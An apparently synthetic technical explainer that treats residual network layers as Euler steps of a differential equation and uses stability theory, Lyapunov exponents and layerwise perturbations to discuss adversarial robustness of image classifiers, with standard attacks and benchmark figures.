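# Neural network layers as steps of a differential equation: layerwise perturbations and adversarial robustness

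## What does it mean to treat a network's depth as time?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a predicted label, by passing it through many layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and computes a new list using weights learned in training. In a residual network, or ResNet, one of the most widely used designs, each layer adds a correction to the state it receives. Since 2017, some mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have treated this addition as one step in numerically solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives the rate at which a quantity changes with time. In this interpretation, the hidden state is a moving point, each layer is a small step in time, and the network's depth is the total time elapsed.

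Much of the interest in treating depth as time comes from a weakness of image classifiers, which make errors when someone changes the input by an amount that a person would barely notice. Mathematicians have long studied how small displacements grow or shrink along the solutions of a differential equation. Researchers have used that theory to choose the perturbations used in training, at the input and at every hidden layer, and to build networks whose dynamics should damp a perturbation before it reaches the output. These methods need to be tested experimentally, and early measurements often overestimated robustness, so the attacks and benchmarks need as much introduction as the equations.

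### The residual layer as an Euler step

Write x_k for the hidden state after k layers and θ_k for the weights of the next layer. A ResNet computes

x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, θ_k),

where f is itself a small network, often just two layers. Now take a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t, θ) and suppose we know the state at time t. Euler's method, the simplest way to advance it, treats the rate of change as constant for a short time h, the step size, and moves the state in a straight line:

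x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h · f(x(t), t, θ).

With h = 1 and the layer number as t, this is the ResNet formula. The method is "explicit" because the right-hand side uses only the state we already have. An implicit method has the unknown new state on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation.

The match is exact, but it is less informative than it seems because the value of h is partly a convention. A network of L layers is an Euler solution over a time of L with steps of 1, and also over a time of 1 with steps of 1/L if we multiply f by L. The differential equation starts to matter when the steps become small. The textbook way to take this limit, as in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), is to fix a total time T, give each of the L layers a step h = T/L, and let L go to infinity. The sequence of hidden states then becomes a curve x(t) that starts at the input and obeys dx/dt = f(x,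 t, θ(t)). Trained networks do not necessarily behave this way. According to the analysis in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022), the gap between a ResNet and its ODE need not close with depth unless the layers vary smoothly from one to the next.

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) uses the continuous limit itself as the model. A neural ODE has a single network f, which takes the time t as an extra input, and an ODE solver computes the output, the solution x(T). If f is continuous in t and Lipschitz in x (the difference between the rates of change at two states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states), the solution exists and is unique. Networks with finite weights and the usual nonlinearities meet these conditions. Because solutions are unique, two different inputs can never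 reach the same state at the same time.

A scalar example, dx/dt = −x/2 with x(0) = 2 and T = 2, shows how the step size affects the output. The initial rate is −1, so with h = 1 the first step gives 2 − 1 = 1. The rate there is −0.5, so the second step gives 0.5. A two-layer ResNet with this f would therefore output 0.5, while the neural ODE outputs the exact solution, 2e^{−1}, or about 0.736. With h = 0.5, the four steps give 1.5, 1.125, 0.844 and 0.633, and the error falls by a little more than half.

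### Where the idea came from

Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, suggested using continuous dynamical systems to represent the high-dimensional functions needed in machine learning. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks*, credit E with first observing the link to ResNets, and they extended it to other networks. They describe PolyNet as approximating an implicit Euler step and FractalNet as resembling a Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates f several times per step. They also used the link to design a new ResNet that computes each update from the previous two states, as a multistep solver does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer version had an error rate of 6.31%, compared with 6.37% for an ordinary 110-layer ResNet.

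The same paper offers an explanation for why trained ResNets keep good accuracy when someone deletes a few residual blocks but often lose accuracy when the deleted layer shrinks the image. Lu and colleagues argue that deleting a block only changes a step size, while the shrinking layers are not part of the ODE. Practical image networks contain several such layers, so a differential equation describes only the stretches between them. The first neural ODE classifier also shrank its input twice before the ODE began.

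Questions related to robustness came up early. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether forward propagation through a deep network is well posed, meaning roughly that small changes to the input don't grow out of control. They expected a network with unstable propagation to generalise badly even if it fit its training data. They derived stability criteria for a simplified ResNet and proposed three architectures designed to satisfy them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations*, survey a field that has since grown to include equations driven by random noise, among them the diffusion models that generate images.

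### How a solver chooses its steps

Once the model is an equation, its output depends on the method used to solve it. Fixed-step solvers use the same h throughout. They include Euler's method and higher-order methods such as Heun's, which takes a trial Euler step, evaluates f at the end of it, and then repeats the step using the average of the rates at the start and end. The methods compare as follows on the scalar example above.

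| Method | Step size h | Evaluations of f | Result at t = 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.236 |
| Euler | 0.5 | 4 | 0.633 | 0.103 |
| Euler | 0.25 | 8 | 0.687 | 0.049 |
| Heun | 1 | 4 | 0.781 | 0.045 |
| Exact solution | | | 0.736 | |

With four evaluations of f each, Heun's method has less than half the error of Euler's method. Evaluations are the natural unit of compute here because each one is a pass through the network f.

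An adaptive solver chooses the step size h using an error tolerance that the user supplies. At each step it computes a candidate for the new state and estimates the candidate's error, usually by comparing two methods of different order. It then divides the estimated error by a permitted error, which is an absolute tolerance plus a relative tolerance times the size of the state. If the ratio is at most 1, the solver keeps the candidate and moves on. Otherwise it tries again with a smaller h (*Hey, that's not an ODE*, 2020). The usual default is the Dormand-Prince method, a fifth-order Runge-Kutta scheme with a fourth-order companion for the error estimate, called dopri5 in the most common software.

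Suppose a solver compares Euler's method with Heun's on the equation dx/dt = −x/2. After one step of length h from x = 2, their results differ by h²/4. If the absolute tolerance is 0.01, the solver rejects a step of h = 1, where the difference is 0.25, and the longest step it can accept is h = 0.2. A tolerance 100 times tighter reduces that limit to 0.02. When x has decayed to 1, the difference is only h²/8, so the solver can accept steps of about 0.28 at the original tolerance. The general rule, which appears in *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020), is that one step of an order-m method makes an error of at most c·h^{m+1} for some constant c, provided h is small enough. Under this bound, a tolerance 100 times tighter requires steps ten times shorter for Euler's method, but only about 2.2 times shorter for a fifth-order method.

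An adaptive neural ODE has no fixed depth. Its closest equivalent to a layer count is the number of evaluations of f, which depends on the input and which Chen and colleagues saw rise during training. An image and a slightly altered copy of it can go through different sequences of steps. Chen and colleagues also proposed changing the tolerance after training to save time. For classification, they found they could loosen it to 0.001 without harm. Their model reached 0.42% test error on the handwritten digits of MNIST, while a similar ResNet reached 0.41%.

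### Backpropagation as a backward equation

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number L that measures how wrong the output is, and for that it needs the gradient of L. Backpropagation finds the gradient by working from the last layer to the first. Its central quantity is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at a given depth. Control theorists call this the costate, and the neural ODE literature usually says "adjoint" (papers on optimal control often give it the opposite sign). Write it as a row vector a_k. By the chain rule, a layer with step size h gives

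a_k = a_{k+1} (I + h · ∂f/∂x),

where I is the identity matrix and ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. Subtract a_{k+1} from both sides, divide by −h, and let h go to zero. The result is the costate equation:

da/dt = −a(t) · ∂f/∂x.

The value of a(t) is known at the final time T, where it is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output state, so the solver runs backward from T to 0. The same pass gives the gradient for the weights, which is the integral of a(t) · ∂f/∂θ over the whole time interval.

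In the scalar example, ∂f/∂x is −1/2. If the loss is x(2), then a(2) = 1, and solving backwards gives a(0) = e^{−1}, about 0.368, so raising the input by 0.1 would raise the output by about 0.037. The two-layer ResNet multiplies a perturbation by 1 − 0.5 at each layer, so its sensitivity is 0.25. The costate at the input measures how strongly each pixel affects the loss, which is what an attacker wants to know.

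One way to compute the costate, used by Chen and colleagues in 2018, is to solve its equation as a separate ODE while recomputing x(t) backwards, which avoids storing the forward pass. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) reports that, on a simulated system of 100 nodes, this method took 5.4 seconds and 1,879 MiB of memory per training epoch, while backpropagation directly through the solver's steps took 3.5 seconds and 15,954 MiB. The 2018 paper originally reported that the backward solve needs only half as many evaluations of f as the forward one, but that figure came from a logging bug, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8. The backward solve is also less accurate, because it makes numerical errors of its own and the recomputed trajectory can drift from the original. Kidger (2022), in *On Neural Differential Equations*, therefore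 prefers differentiating through the solver's own steps where memory allows, and ranks the backward costate equation last of three options, behind solvers whose steps can be reversed exactly. In an attack on a neural ODE, an inaccurate gradient may point the wrong way and make the model look safer than it is, which is a form of gradient masking.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

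An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a set limit, to make a model err. The limit, or budget, is usually a bound ε on either the L-infinity norm of the change δ, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ. On CIFAR-10, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing every value by the full L-infinity budget produces a change of L2 length 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few pixels. Robustness figures for different budgets are therefore not comparable, and neither are figures for different datasets.

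The most reliable general defence so far is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed inputs. Write F_θ for the whole network with weights θ, and y for the correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state the objective in its usual form:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(F_θ(x + δ), y).

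In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to each input, while the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights for which that change does little damage. Many recent systems use a variant called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean inputs against stability under perturbation with an adjustable coefficient.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the common ten-step version takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training iteration. A neural ODE can require even more. rajatvd's blog post *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations and Adversarial Attacks* reports small experiments in which each solve took 20 to 30 evaluations of f after ordinary training and hundreds after adversarial training.

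Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a better attack might always exist. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. It is a lower limit, and is usually much smaller than robust accuracy.

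### The standard attacks

Five names recur in the literature.

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss at the input once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, repeats smaller steps of this kind from a random starting point and after each one projects the change back into the budget. For L-infinity the update is δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇L)), with step length α. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the closely related BIM, which takes the same repeated steps from the clean image.
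- **CW**, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for a small change that pushes the score of some wrong class above the score of the right one. Many authors keep only this difference of scores, the "CW loss", and maximise it with PGD.
- **SPSA**, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, needs no backpropagation: it estimates the gradient from the loss at pairs of points a small random displacement either side of the current input.
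- **AutoAttack** runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists four attacks in AutoAttack. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step length. One raises the usual training loss, and the other targets chosen wrong classes with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and uses no gradients, so a defense that only makes a model's gradients less useful gives less protection against it.

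Even so, AutoAttack is a fixed procedure and can miss a peculiarity of a particular defence. The stricter test is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence.

### Today's benchmark level

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects a score when someone finds a stronger attack. As of April 2026, the top model for CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 is the largest one from Bartoldson and colleagues, a wide ResNet trained adversarially on 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. In last place, an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy falls to 0.0% under attack. The adversarially trained network from the 2018 paper that established PGD training scores 44.04% under attack.

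The corrections matter for the second-place model, MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the top model after training. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the added operation, slightly below the top model's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of the leaderboard's 98 models for this setting, still reports 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy and 53.44% as the average.

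The best AutoAttack result without such a correction comes from outside the table. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, which relies on attention instead of convolutions, and reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. For an L2 budget of 0.5, they report 86.06%. Older L-infinity results on CIFAR-10 should therefore be compared with a level of about 74 to 75%, and every model near that level was adversarially trained on very large amounts of synthetic data. PGD scores should first be adjusted down slightly, because for models of this kind, 40 steps of PGD on the CW loss give accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

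A perfect score is probably out of reach under these rules. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs to a ceiling near 90%, and in a small study people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right. Many of the images they got wrong no longer looked like what they were labeled as.

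## How does a small change to the input or a hidden layer grow with depth?

The costate measures how an input change affects a single number, the loss. To find out what happens to the change itself on its way through the network, take a trajectory x(t) of dx/dt = f(x, t, θ) and a second trajectory that starts from a slightly different input, x(0) + ξ(0). The gap between them, ξ(t), is the displacement at time t, and its rate of change is

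dξ/dt = f(x + ξ, t, θ) − f(x, t, θ).

If ξ is tiny, f is almost linear across the gap, and the right-hand side is the Jacobian times ξ. This gives the variational equation:

dξ/dt = J(t) ξ, where J(t) is ∂f/∂x at the point x(t).

The equation is linear in ξ, even for a nonlinear network, because J(t) depends only on the original trajectory. Each input has its own trajectory and therefore its own J(t), so the same change can grow on one image and shrink on another.

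In a ResNet with step size h, one layer turns ξ_k into ξ_k + h J_k ξ_k. After N layers,

ξ_N = (I + hJ_{N−1}) ⋯ (I + hJ_1)(I + hJ_0) ξ_0.

Backpropagation multiplies the same factors, starting from the output. The product a_k ξ_k of costate and displacement is therefore the same at every depth and equals the first-order change in the loss, so one backward pass is enough to find how any input change affects the loss. A forward pass of the variational equation follows only one input change, but it gives the effect on the whole state at every depth.

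In *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* (2022), Jaroudi, Malý and colleagues checked how well the linear variational equation predicts real displacements. They trained fully connected networks of 150 layers, with h = 1/50, on MNIST digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the input and measured the displacement at each depth. The equation approximated the measured growth well, both in ordinary ResNets and in networks trained with the researchers' own optimiser.

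An attacker can also use this equation. Jaroudi and colleagues computed the matrix that turns input changes into output changes, solved for the smallest input change that would make a wrong class's output equal the right one's, took a short step in that direction and repeated the calculation from the new point. With 15 steps of equal length, this attack succeeded more often than PGD on most of the ordinary ResNets, but not on the networks trained with the new optimiser. Repeating the calculation matters because J(t) changes as the input moves, so a linear prediction made at the clean image becomes less accurate with distance.

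### Adding up changes from every layer

Now suppose that the hidden state is also altered on the way, by an amount d_k just after layer k. Write M_k for I + hJ_k. For two layers,

ξ_1 = M_0 ξ_0 + d_1,

ξ_2 = M_1 M_0 ξ_0 + M_1 d_1 + d_2.

Each change passes through only the layers that come after it, and the results add up.

In continuous time, the changes enter as a source term u(t) in the equation dξ/dt = J(t) ξ + u(t). The counterpart of a product of layers is the transition matrix Φ(t, s), which turns a displacement at time s into the displacement at time t when u = 0. It satisfies ∂Φ/∂t = J(t) Φ and Φ(s, s) = I. We also need the properties Φ(t, r) Φ(r, s) = Φ(t, s) and Φ(t, s)⁻¹ = Φ(s, t), which Mierczyński (2014) lists in *Instability in linear cooperative systems of ordinary differential equations*.

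Without a source, ξ(t) = Φ(t, 0) c for a constant vector c, the initial displacement. With a source, let c vary with time. Differentiating Φ(t, 0) c(t) gives J(t) ξ + Φ(t, 0) dc/dt, and this matches the equation only if dc/dt = Φ(0, t) u(t). Integrating from 0 to T and multiplying by Φ(T, 0) gives the variation-of-constants formula:

ξ(T) = Φ(T, 0) ξ(0) + ∫₀ᵀ Φ(T, s) u(s) ds.

The first term is the effect of the input change, and the integral sums the effects of the changes at every depth. The formula also covers small changes ω in the weights and β in the biases. Jaroudi and colleagues show that in the model dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), where σ is the activation function, these changes act as the source σ′(Wx + b) ⊙ (ωx + β), where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication.

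### Tracing a hidden change back to the input

The final value of c is an input change that alone produces the same output displacement as the original input change and all the hidden changes together. For a single hidden change d at time s, the equivalent input change is Φ(0, s) d.

Under dx/dt = −x, a displacement shrinks to e^{−t} times its initial size by time t. A hidden change of 0.01 is therefore equivalent to an input change of 0.01 × e, or about 0.027, if it occurs at time 1, and about 0.074 if it occurs at time 2. An attacker limited to input changes of 8/255, about 0.031, could reproduce the first hidden change but not the second. Where the dynamics expand displacements, the equivalent input change is smaller than the hidden one. In several dimensions, the input change equivalent to a hidden change d at time s has a length between ‖d‖ divided by the largest singular value of Φ(s,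 0) and ‖d‖ divided by the smallest. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions.

For a neural ODE that meets the usual Lipschitz condition, any change to a hidden state, even a large one, can be reproduced by changing the input. Solving the equation backward from the altered state to time 0 gives the required input. That input may still be useless to an attacker, since it can exceed the perturbation budget or contain impossible pixel values.

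In a ResNet, a small change to a hidden layer may not correspond to any change in the input. Tracing it back requires every factor I + hJ_k to be invertible, which holds whenever h times the norm of J_k is below 1. This fails for the Euler version of dx/dt = −x with h = 1, where a single layer maps every input to x − x = 0, so no input change can produce a nonzero hidden change. With h = 0.5, two layers multiply a change by 0.25, so producing a hidden change of 0.01 after the second layer takes an input change of 0.04. Layers that widen the state also create hidden directions that no input change can reach, so training on hidden-layer changes can expose a network to disturbances outside the input threat model.

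### Two bounds on growth

The product of Jacobians describes one trajectory at a time. A bound that holds for all inputs has to replace the Jacobians with something simpler. Let C be a Lipschitz constant of f, so that no Jacobian has a norm above C. Each factor I + hJ_k then stretches a displacement by at most 1 + hC, which is at most e^{hC}, and the factors for a total time T multiply to at most e^{CT}. The continuous version of this is Grönwall's bound:

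‖x₁(T) − x₂(T)‖ ≤ e^{CT} ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖.

*Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) uses Grönwall's bound to justify limiting the Lipschitz constant C of a neural ODE's dynamics. The bound is valid but crude, because C measures how fast a displacement can change, regardless of whether it grows or shrinks. For dx/dt = −x, C is 1, so the bound permits growth by a factor of e^T, even though every displacement shrinks by that factor.

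A better bound follows from the length of the displacement. Differentiating ‖ξ‖² gives 2 ξᵀJξ. Only the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, contributes to this expression, since the rest of J merely rotates ξ. The largest value of ξᵀJξ for a displacement of length 1 is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, which is the logarithmic norm μ(J). Hence

‖ξ(T)‖ ≤ exp(∫₀ᵀ μ(J(t)) dt) ‖ξ(0)‖.

Unlike C, the logarithmic norm can be negative, and displacements then shrink with depth. The logarithmic norm also never exceeds the ordinary norm of J, so this bound is at least as tight as Grönwall's.

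For larger displacements, it isn't enough to know J along one trajectory. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, use the one-sided Lipschitz condition

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ δ ‖x − y‖²

for all pairs of states x and y, which limits the growth of any gap, large or small, to e^{δT}. For the model dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), the Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the activation function. The slopes depend on the input, so δ has to be the largest value of μ(DA) over all the slopes that can occur. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, give an algorithm for this calculation, including a version for weights that vary with time. Some certificates of robustness rest on the same quantity.

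Making δ negative everywhere would guarantee that every perturbation shrinks, but De Marinis and colleagues warn that it can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, so they aim for a moderate growth factor above 1. The whole model's sensitivity also depends on the layers outside the flow. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) considers a network with one linear layer before the ODE and one after it, and multiplies the flow's bound by the norms of both layers. Even if the flow is contracting, a later layer with large weights can still amplify an attack.

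### A matrix with negative eigenvalues that amplifies

The gap between the bounds and the true growth can be enormous even in two dimensions. Take a constant Jacobian with both eigenvalues equal to −1:

J = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]].

The transition matrix over one unit of time is e^{−1} [[1, 10], [0, 1]]. An initial displacement of (0, 0.01) becomes about (0.037, 0.004), because the entry of 10 adds a multiple of the second coordinate to the first faster than either decays. The largest growth factor over all directions is the matrix's largest singular value, about 3.7.

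The symmetric part of J is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]]. Its largest eigenvalue is 4, so the logarithmic-norm bound is e⁴, or about 55. The ordinary norm of J is about 10.1, which gives a Grönwall bound of about 24,000. The table compares these bounds with the growth in ResNets that take Euler steps with the same J.

| Case, over one unit of time | Largest growth factor |
|---|---|
| Exact solution of the ODE | 3.7 |
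| Ten Euler layers, h = 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Two Euler layers, h = 0.5 | 5.0 |
| One Euler layer, h = 1 | 10 |
| Logarithmic-norm bound for the ODE | 55 |
| Grönwall bound | 24,000 |

Even the better bound is about 15 times too large, because it uses the worst possible growth rate throughout. A displacement along (1, 1) starts out growing at rate 4, but it soon turns toward the first axis, where it shrinks at rate 1.

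### Why the eigenvalues mislead

With a constant J, negative eigenvalues guarantee that every displacement eventually shrinks to zero. But in the example, the displacement that started as (0, 0.01) doesn't return to its original length until about t = 3.6, and a network that reads out its answer at t = 1 does so when the displacement is near its largest. Such temporary growth occurs when the eigenvectors of J are far from perpendicular or when, as here, J has too few of them to span the space. Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, give a simple test for a two-by-two matrix with a repeated eigenvalue λ and a corner entry c. Some displacement grows at first if λ + |c|/2 is positive. In the example that sum is −1 + 5 = 4, which is again the logarithmic norm.

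If J varies with time, negative eigenvalues no longer guarantee that a displacement shrinks, even in the long run. Suppose the example's J acts for one unit of time, then its transpose for one unit, and the two keep alternating. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue −1, but J moves a displacement into the direction that its transpose amplifies most, and the transpose moves it back. Each pair of steps multiplies the worst displacement by 3.7², or about 13.8, so after five pairs it is about 500,000 times its original length. Mierczyński also builds unstable systems by alternating two constant matrices whose eigenvalues are all negative. A ResNet or a neural ODE with piecewise constant weights has this structure, with a different matrix in each layer.

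Smoothly varying matrices can do the same. Josić and Rosenbaum explain an example due to Vinograd, in which J(t) has eigenvalues −1 and −10 at all times and yet some displacements grow like e^{2t}. Here J(t) is a fixed matrix, [[−10, 12], [0, −1]], rotated at a constant rate. At any moment, displacements within a certain wedge of directions lengthen. A displacement would soon leave the wedge and decay if the matrix stood still, but it can stay inside indefinitely because the wedge rotates too. In a frame that rotates with the matrix, the system has constant coefficients and eigenvalues of 2 and −13, and the eigenvalue 2 is the growth rate. Josić and Rosenbaum also describe a reverse case, due to Wu, where one eigenvalue is always 2 but every displacement dies out.

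A perturbation can grow even without rotation. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) uses the example's matrix with e^{2t} in place of the 10. The eigenvalues stay at −1, but the growing corner entry makes the first coordinate grow to infinity.

A system with negative eigenvalues remains stable in the long run if its matrix changes slowly enough, according to *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023), which attributes the instability to eigenvectors that change quickly. Trained ResNets don't necessarily satisfy this condition, and slow change doesn't prevent temporary growth, which can occur even when J is constant.

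A proof in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) mistakenly derives a bound on the norm of the state directly from eigenvalues with negative real parts. A sound argument needs a condition on the logarithmic norm, or on some other quantity that controls length at every moment.

### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Neither bound gives the actual growth for a particular input. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent does. It is the average exponential growth rate of the worst small displacement over a chosen time:

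λ_max(T, x₀) = (1/T) ln σ_max(Φ(T, 0)),

where σ_max is the largest singular value and Φ belongs to the trajectory that starts at x₀. A positive exponent means that some displacement has grown by time T. Using the other singular values gives one exponent for each dimension. For the constant J above, λ_max is about 1.31 at T = 1 and about −0.22 at T = 5, and it approaches −1 as T goes to infinity. The choice of time therefore matters, and a network's output depends on the state at its own final time.

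Large exponents often occur near a classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie. Inputs on opposite sides have to end up far apart, so the flow stretches the space between them. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) shows that for two Gaussian classes of equal spread and frequency, the exponent of an ideally trained classifier, measured at its output probability, is highest exactly on the boundary. If the exponent is measured instead at the raw score that the network converts to a probability, the result depends on the loss. Training with squared error on labels of ±1 still puts the peak on the boundary. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the ideal score is a linear function of the input, so its exponent is the same everywhere.

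The link is weaker still in the hidden layers. Panahi and colleagues construct a network with two hidden coordinates, one of which the last layer ignores. Displacements grow by a factor of 1.01 in the hidden state on the decision boundary, and by a factor of 2.04 at a distance of 1 from it. But most of the growth away from the boundary is in the ignored coordinate, so it can't affect the predicted label. A large hidden exponent may indicate sensitivity that is irrelevant to an attack.

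### Penalising large exponents

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, tried to make networks more robust by reducing these exponents during training. They trained neural ODEs on 4,000 points to separate "two moons", a pair of interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The state had only two dimensions, so that they could plot the exponent for every input. Each neural ODE ran for T = 10 in Euler steps of 0.1, and a trainable linear layer then converted the final state into a prediction. The training loss was squared error.

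They tested two designs. The first used the same network f at all times, with two internal layers of five units. The second used a simpler f with five sets of weights, switching to a new set every two units of time. In both, a ridge of high exponents ran along the decision boundary, but didn't match it exactly because the exponents leave out the last layer. On the ridge, the first design stretched displacements in both directions, while the second stretched them in one direction and compressed them in the other. Both networks did most of the straightening of the curved boundary early on, then spent the remaining time moving the classes apart.

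The penalty adds to the training loss γ times the average, over the training points, of

max{λ_max([0, T₁], x₀), δ}.

Here λ_max([0, T₁], x₀) is the exponent from time 0 to T₁, and δ = 0.05 is a threshold below which the penalty is constant and so does not affect the weights. Kuehn and Wöhrer set γ to 2 for the first design and 20 for the second, and trained each network with and without the penalty, starting from the same initial weights.

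Applying the penalty to the whole interval, T₁ = 10, hardly changed the predictions in the first design. The exponents fell by similar amounts almost everywhere and the trajectories became shorter, but the last layer compensated. For example, if every displacement at the end of the flow is half as long as before, every exponent over the ten units of time falls by (ln 2)/10, or about 0.07, but the last layer can cancel the effect on the output by doubling its weights. The penalty then falls while the sensitivity of the whole model stays the same. In the second design, penalising the whole interval also left the boundary much the same and slowed training.

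Penalising only early time, with T₁ = 2 in the first design, widened the band of inputs for which the network's confidence was within 0.1 of an even split and removed the ridge of high exponents near the centre of the plot. The network still separated the two crescents. The second design behaved similarly with T₁ = 6, which covers three of its five sets of weights. Kuehn and Wöhrer's explanation is that the early penalty limits the fast stretching that contributes most to separating the classes, but leaves the later dynamics free enough to complete the separation. Penalising only early time also takes less computation, since the gradient of the penalty requires a second backpropagation only through the penalised interval. They estimate that this computation grows with the square of T₁, so T₁ = 2 would need about one twenty-fifth as much as T₁ = 10.

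The explanation is plausible, but the penalty does not guarantee that it holds. The later dynamics can stretch displacements again, and the last layer's weights adjusted in the early-time runs too. This adjustment did not undo the whole effect, but that result comes from only two small networks on one dataset.

A wider band of low confidence doesn't necessarily make a model harder to attack. An attacker only has to push an input across the line where the classes tie, and the band can widen on both sides of that line without moving the line further from the data. Panahi and colleagues estimate the distance from an input to the boundary as the size of the score divided by the size of its gradient. If training halves both, the model is less confident but the estimated distance stays the same. Kuehn and Wöhrer suggest that attacked inputs landing in the band might be easier to detect, which would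 be a separate benefit.

The paper reports no adversarial attacks or robust accuracy figures, and it leaves image classification to future work. The results may not carry over to that task. The paper cites earlier work on feedforward networks. Beyond a certain width, those networks had positive exponents for all inputs, and the last layer could separate the classes almost by itself, even with the earlier weights frozen at random values. In such a network, a penalty on the hidden exponents would act on the part of the model that matters least to the decision.

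## What happens when training perturbs hidden layers as well as the input?

Ordinary adversarial training changes only the input. But backpropagation also computes the costate at every hidden layer, which gives the direction in which a small change to that layer would raise the loss fastest. Training can use these gradients to add a perturbation r_k to the hidden state x_k at any depth, so that the next layer receives x_k + r_k. The objective becomes

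minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max_{r_0, …, r_N} L,

where each r_k has its own budget. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which only r_0, the change to the input, may differ from zero. Researchers found several ways to approximate this inner maximum without using differential equations.

### Perturbing a learned representation

In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) split a network into lower layers, which turn an image into a representation, and upper layers, which classify that representation. For each training image, the method takes four steps.

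1. Run the image through the lower layers to get its representation.
2. Run the representation through the upper layers and backpropagate to get the gradient at the representation.
3. Change the representation by a fixed L2 length c in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Run the changed representation through the upper layers and use the result to update the weights of both parts.

Training on perturbed representations did worse than the same procedure applied to the input. On MNIST, with attacks of L2 length 1.5, a small network trained on perturbed inputs classified 86.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 64.6% for one trained on perturbed representations and 7.4% for one trained normally. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to an L2 length of 0.5 and batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's activations), accuracy was 57.4% with perturbed representations and 73.8% with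 ordinary training. The ordinary network's high score shows that these single-step attacks were weak.

Huang and colleagues blamed the growth of perturbations between the input and the representation. Suppose the lower layers stretch an input change by a factor of ten. Hidden perturbations limited to length c then cover only input changes of length up to c/10. Raising the limit tenfold would cover input changes up to length c, but it would also expose the upper layers to large hidden changes in every other direction, including many that no small input change produces.

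### Reusing gradients from the previous batch

Finding a hidden perturbation takes an extra forward and backward pass. Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues avoided these extra passes in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017). Their method stores the gradient at every layer after each batch of images. For the next batch, it takes the signs of the stored gradients, scales them by the range of the gradients at each layer, and adds the result to the activations before updating the weights.

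The stored gradients come from different images, usually of other classes, but adding them at every layer still lowers accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.4% accuracy to 48.6% under the weakest such perturbation and to 14.2% under the strongest. Adding a stored gradient to the input alone had almost no effect. Part of the difference arises because the total perturbation is larger when every layer receives one.

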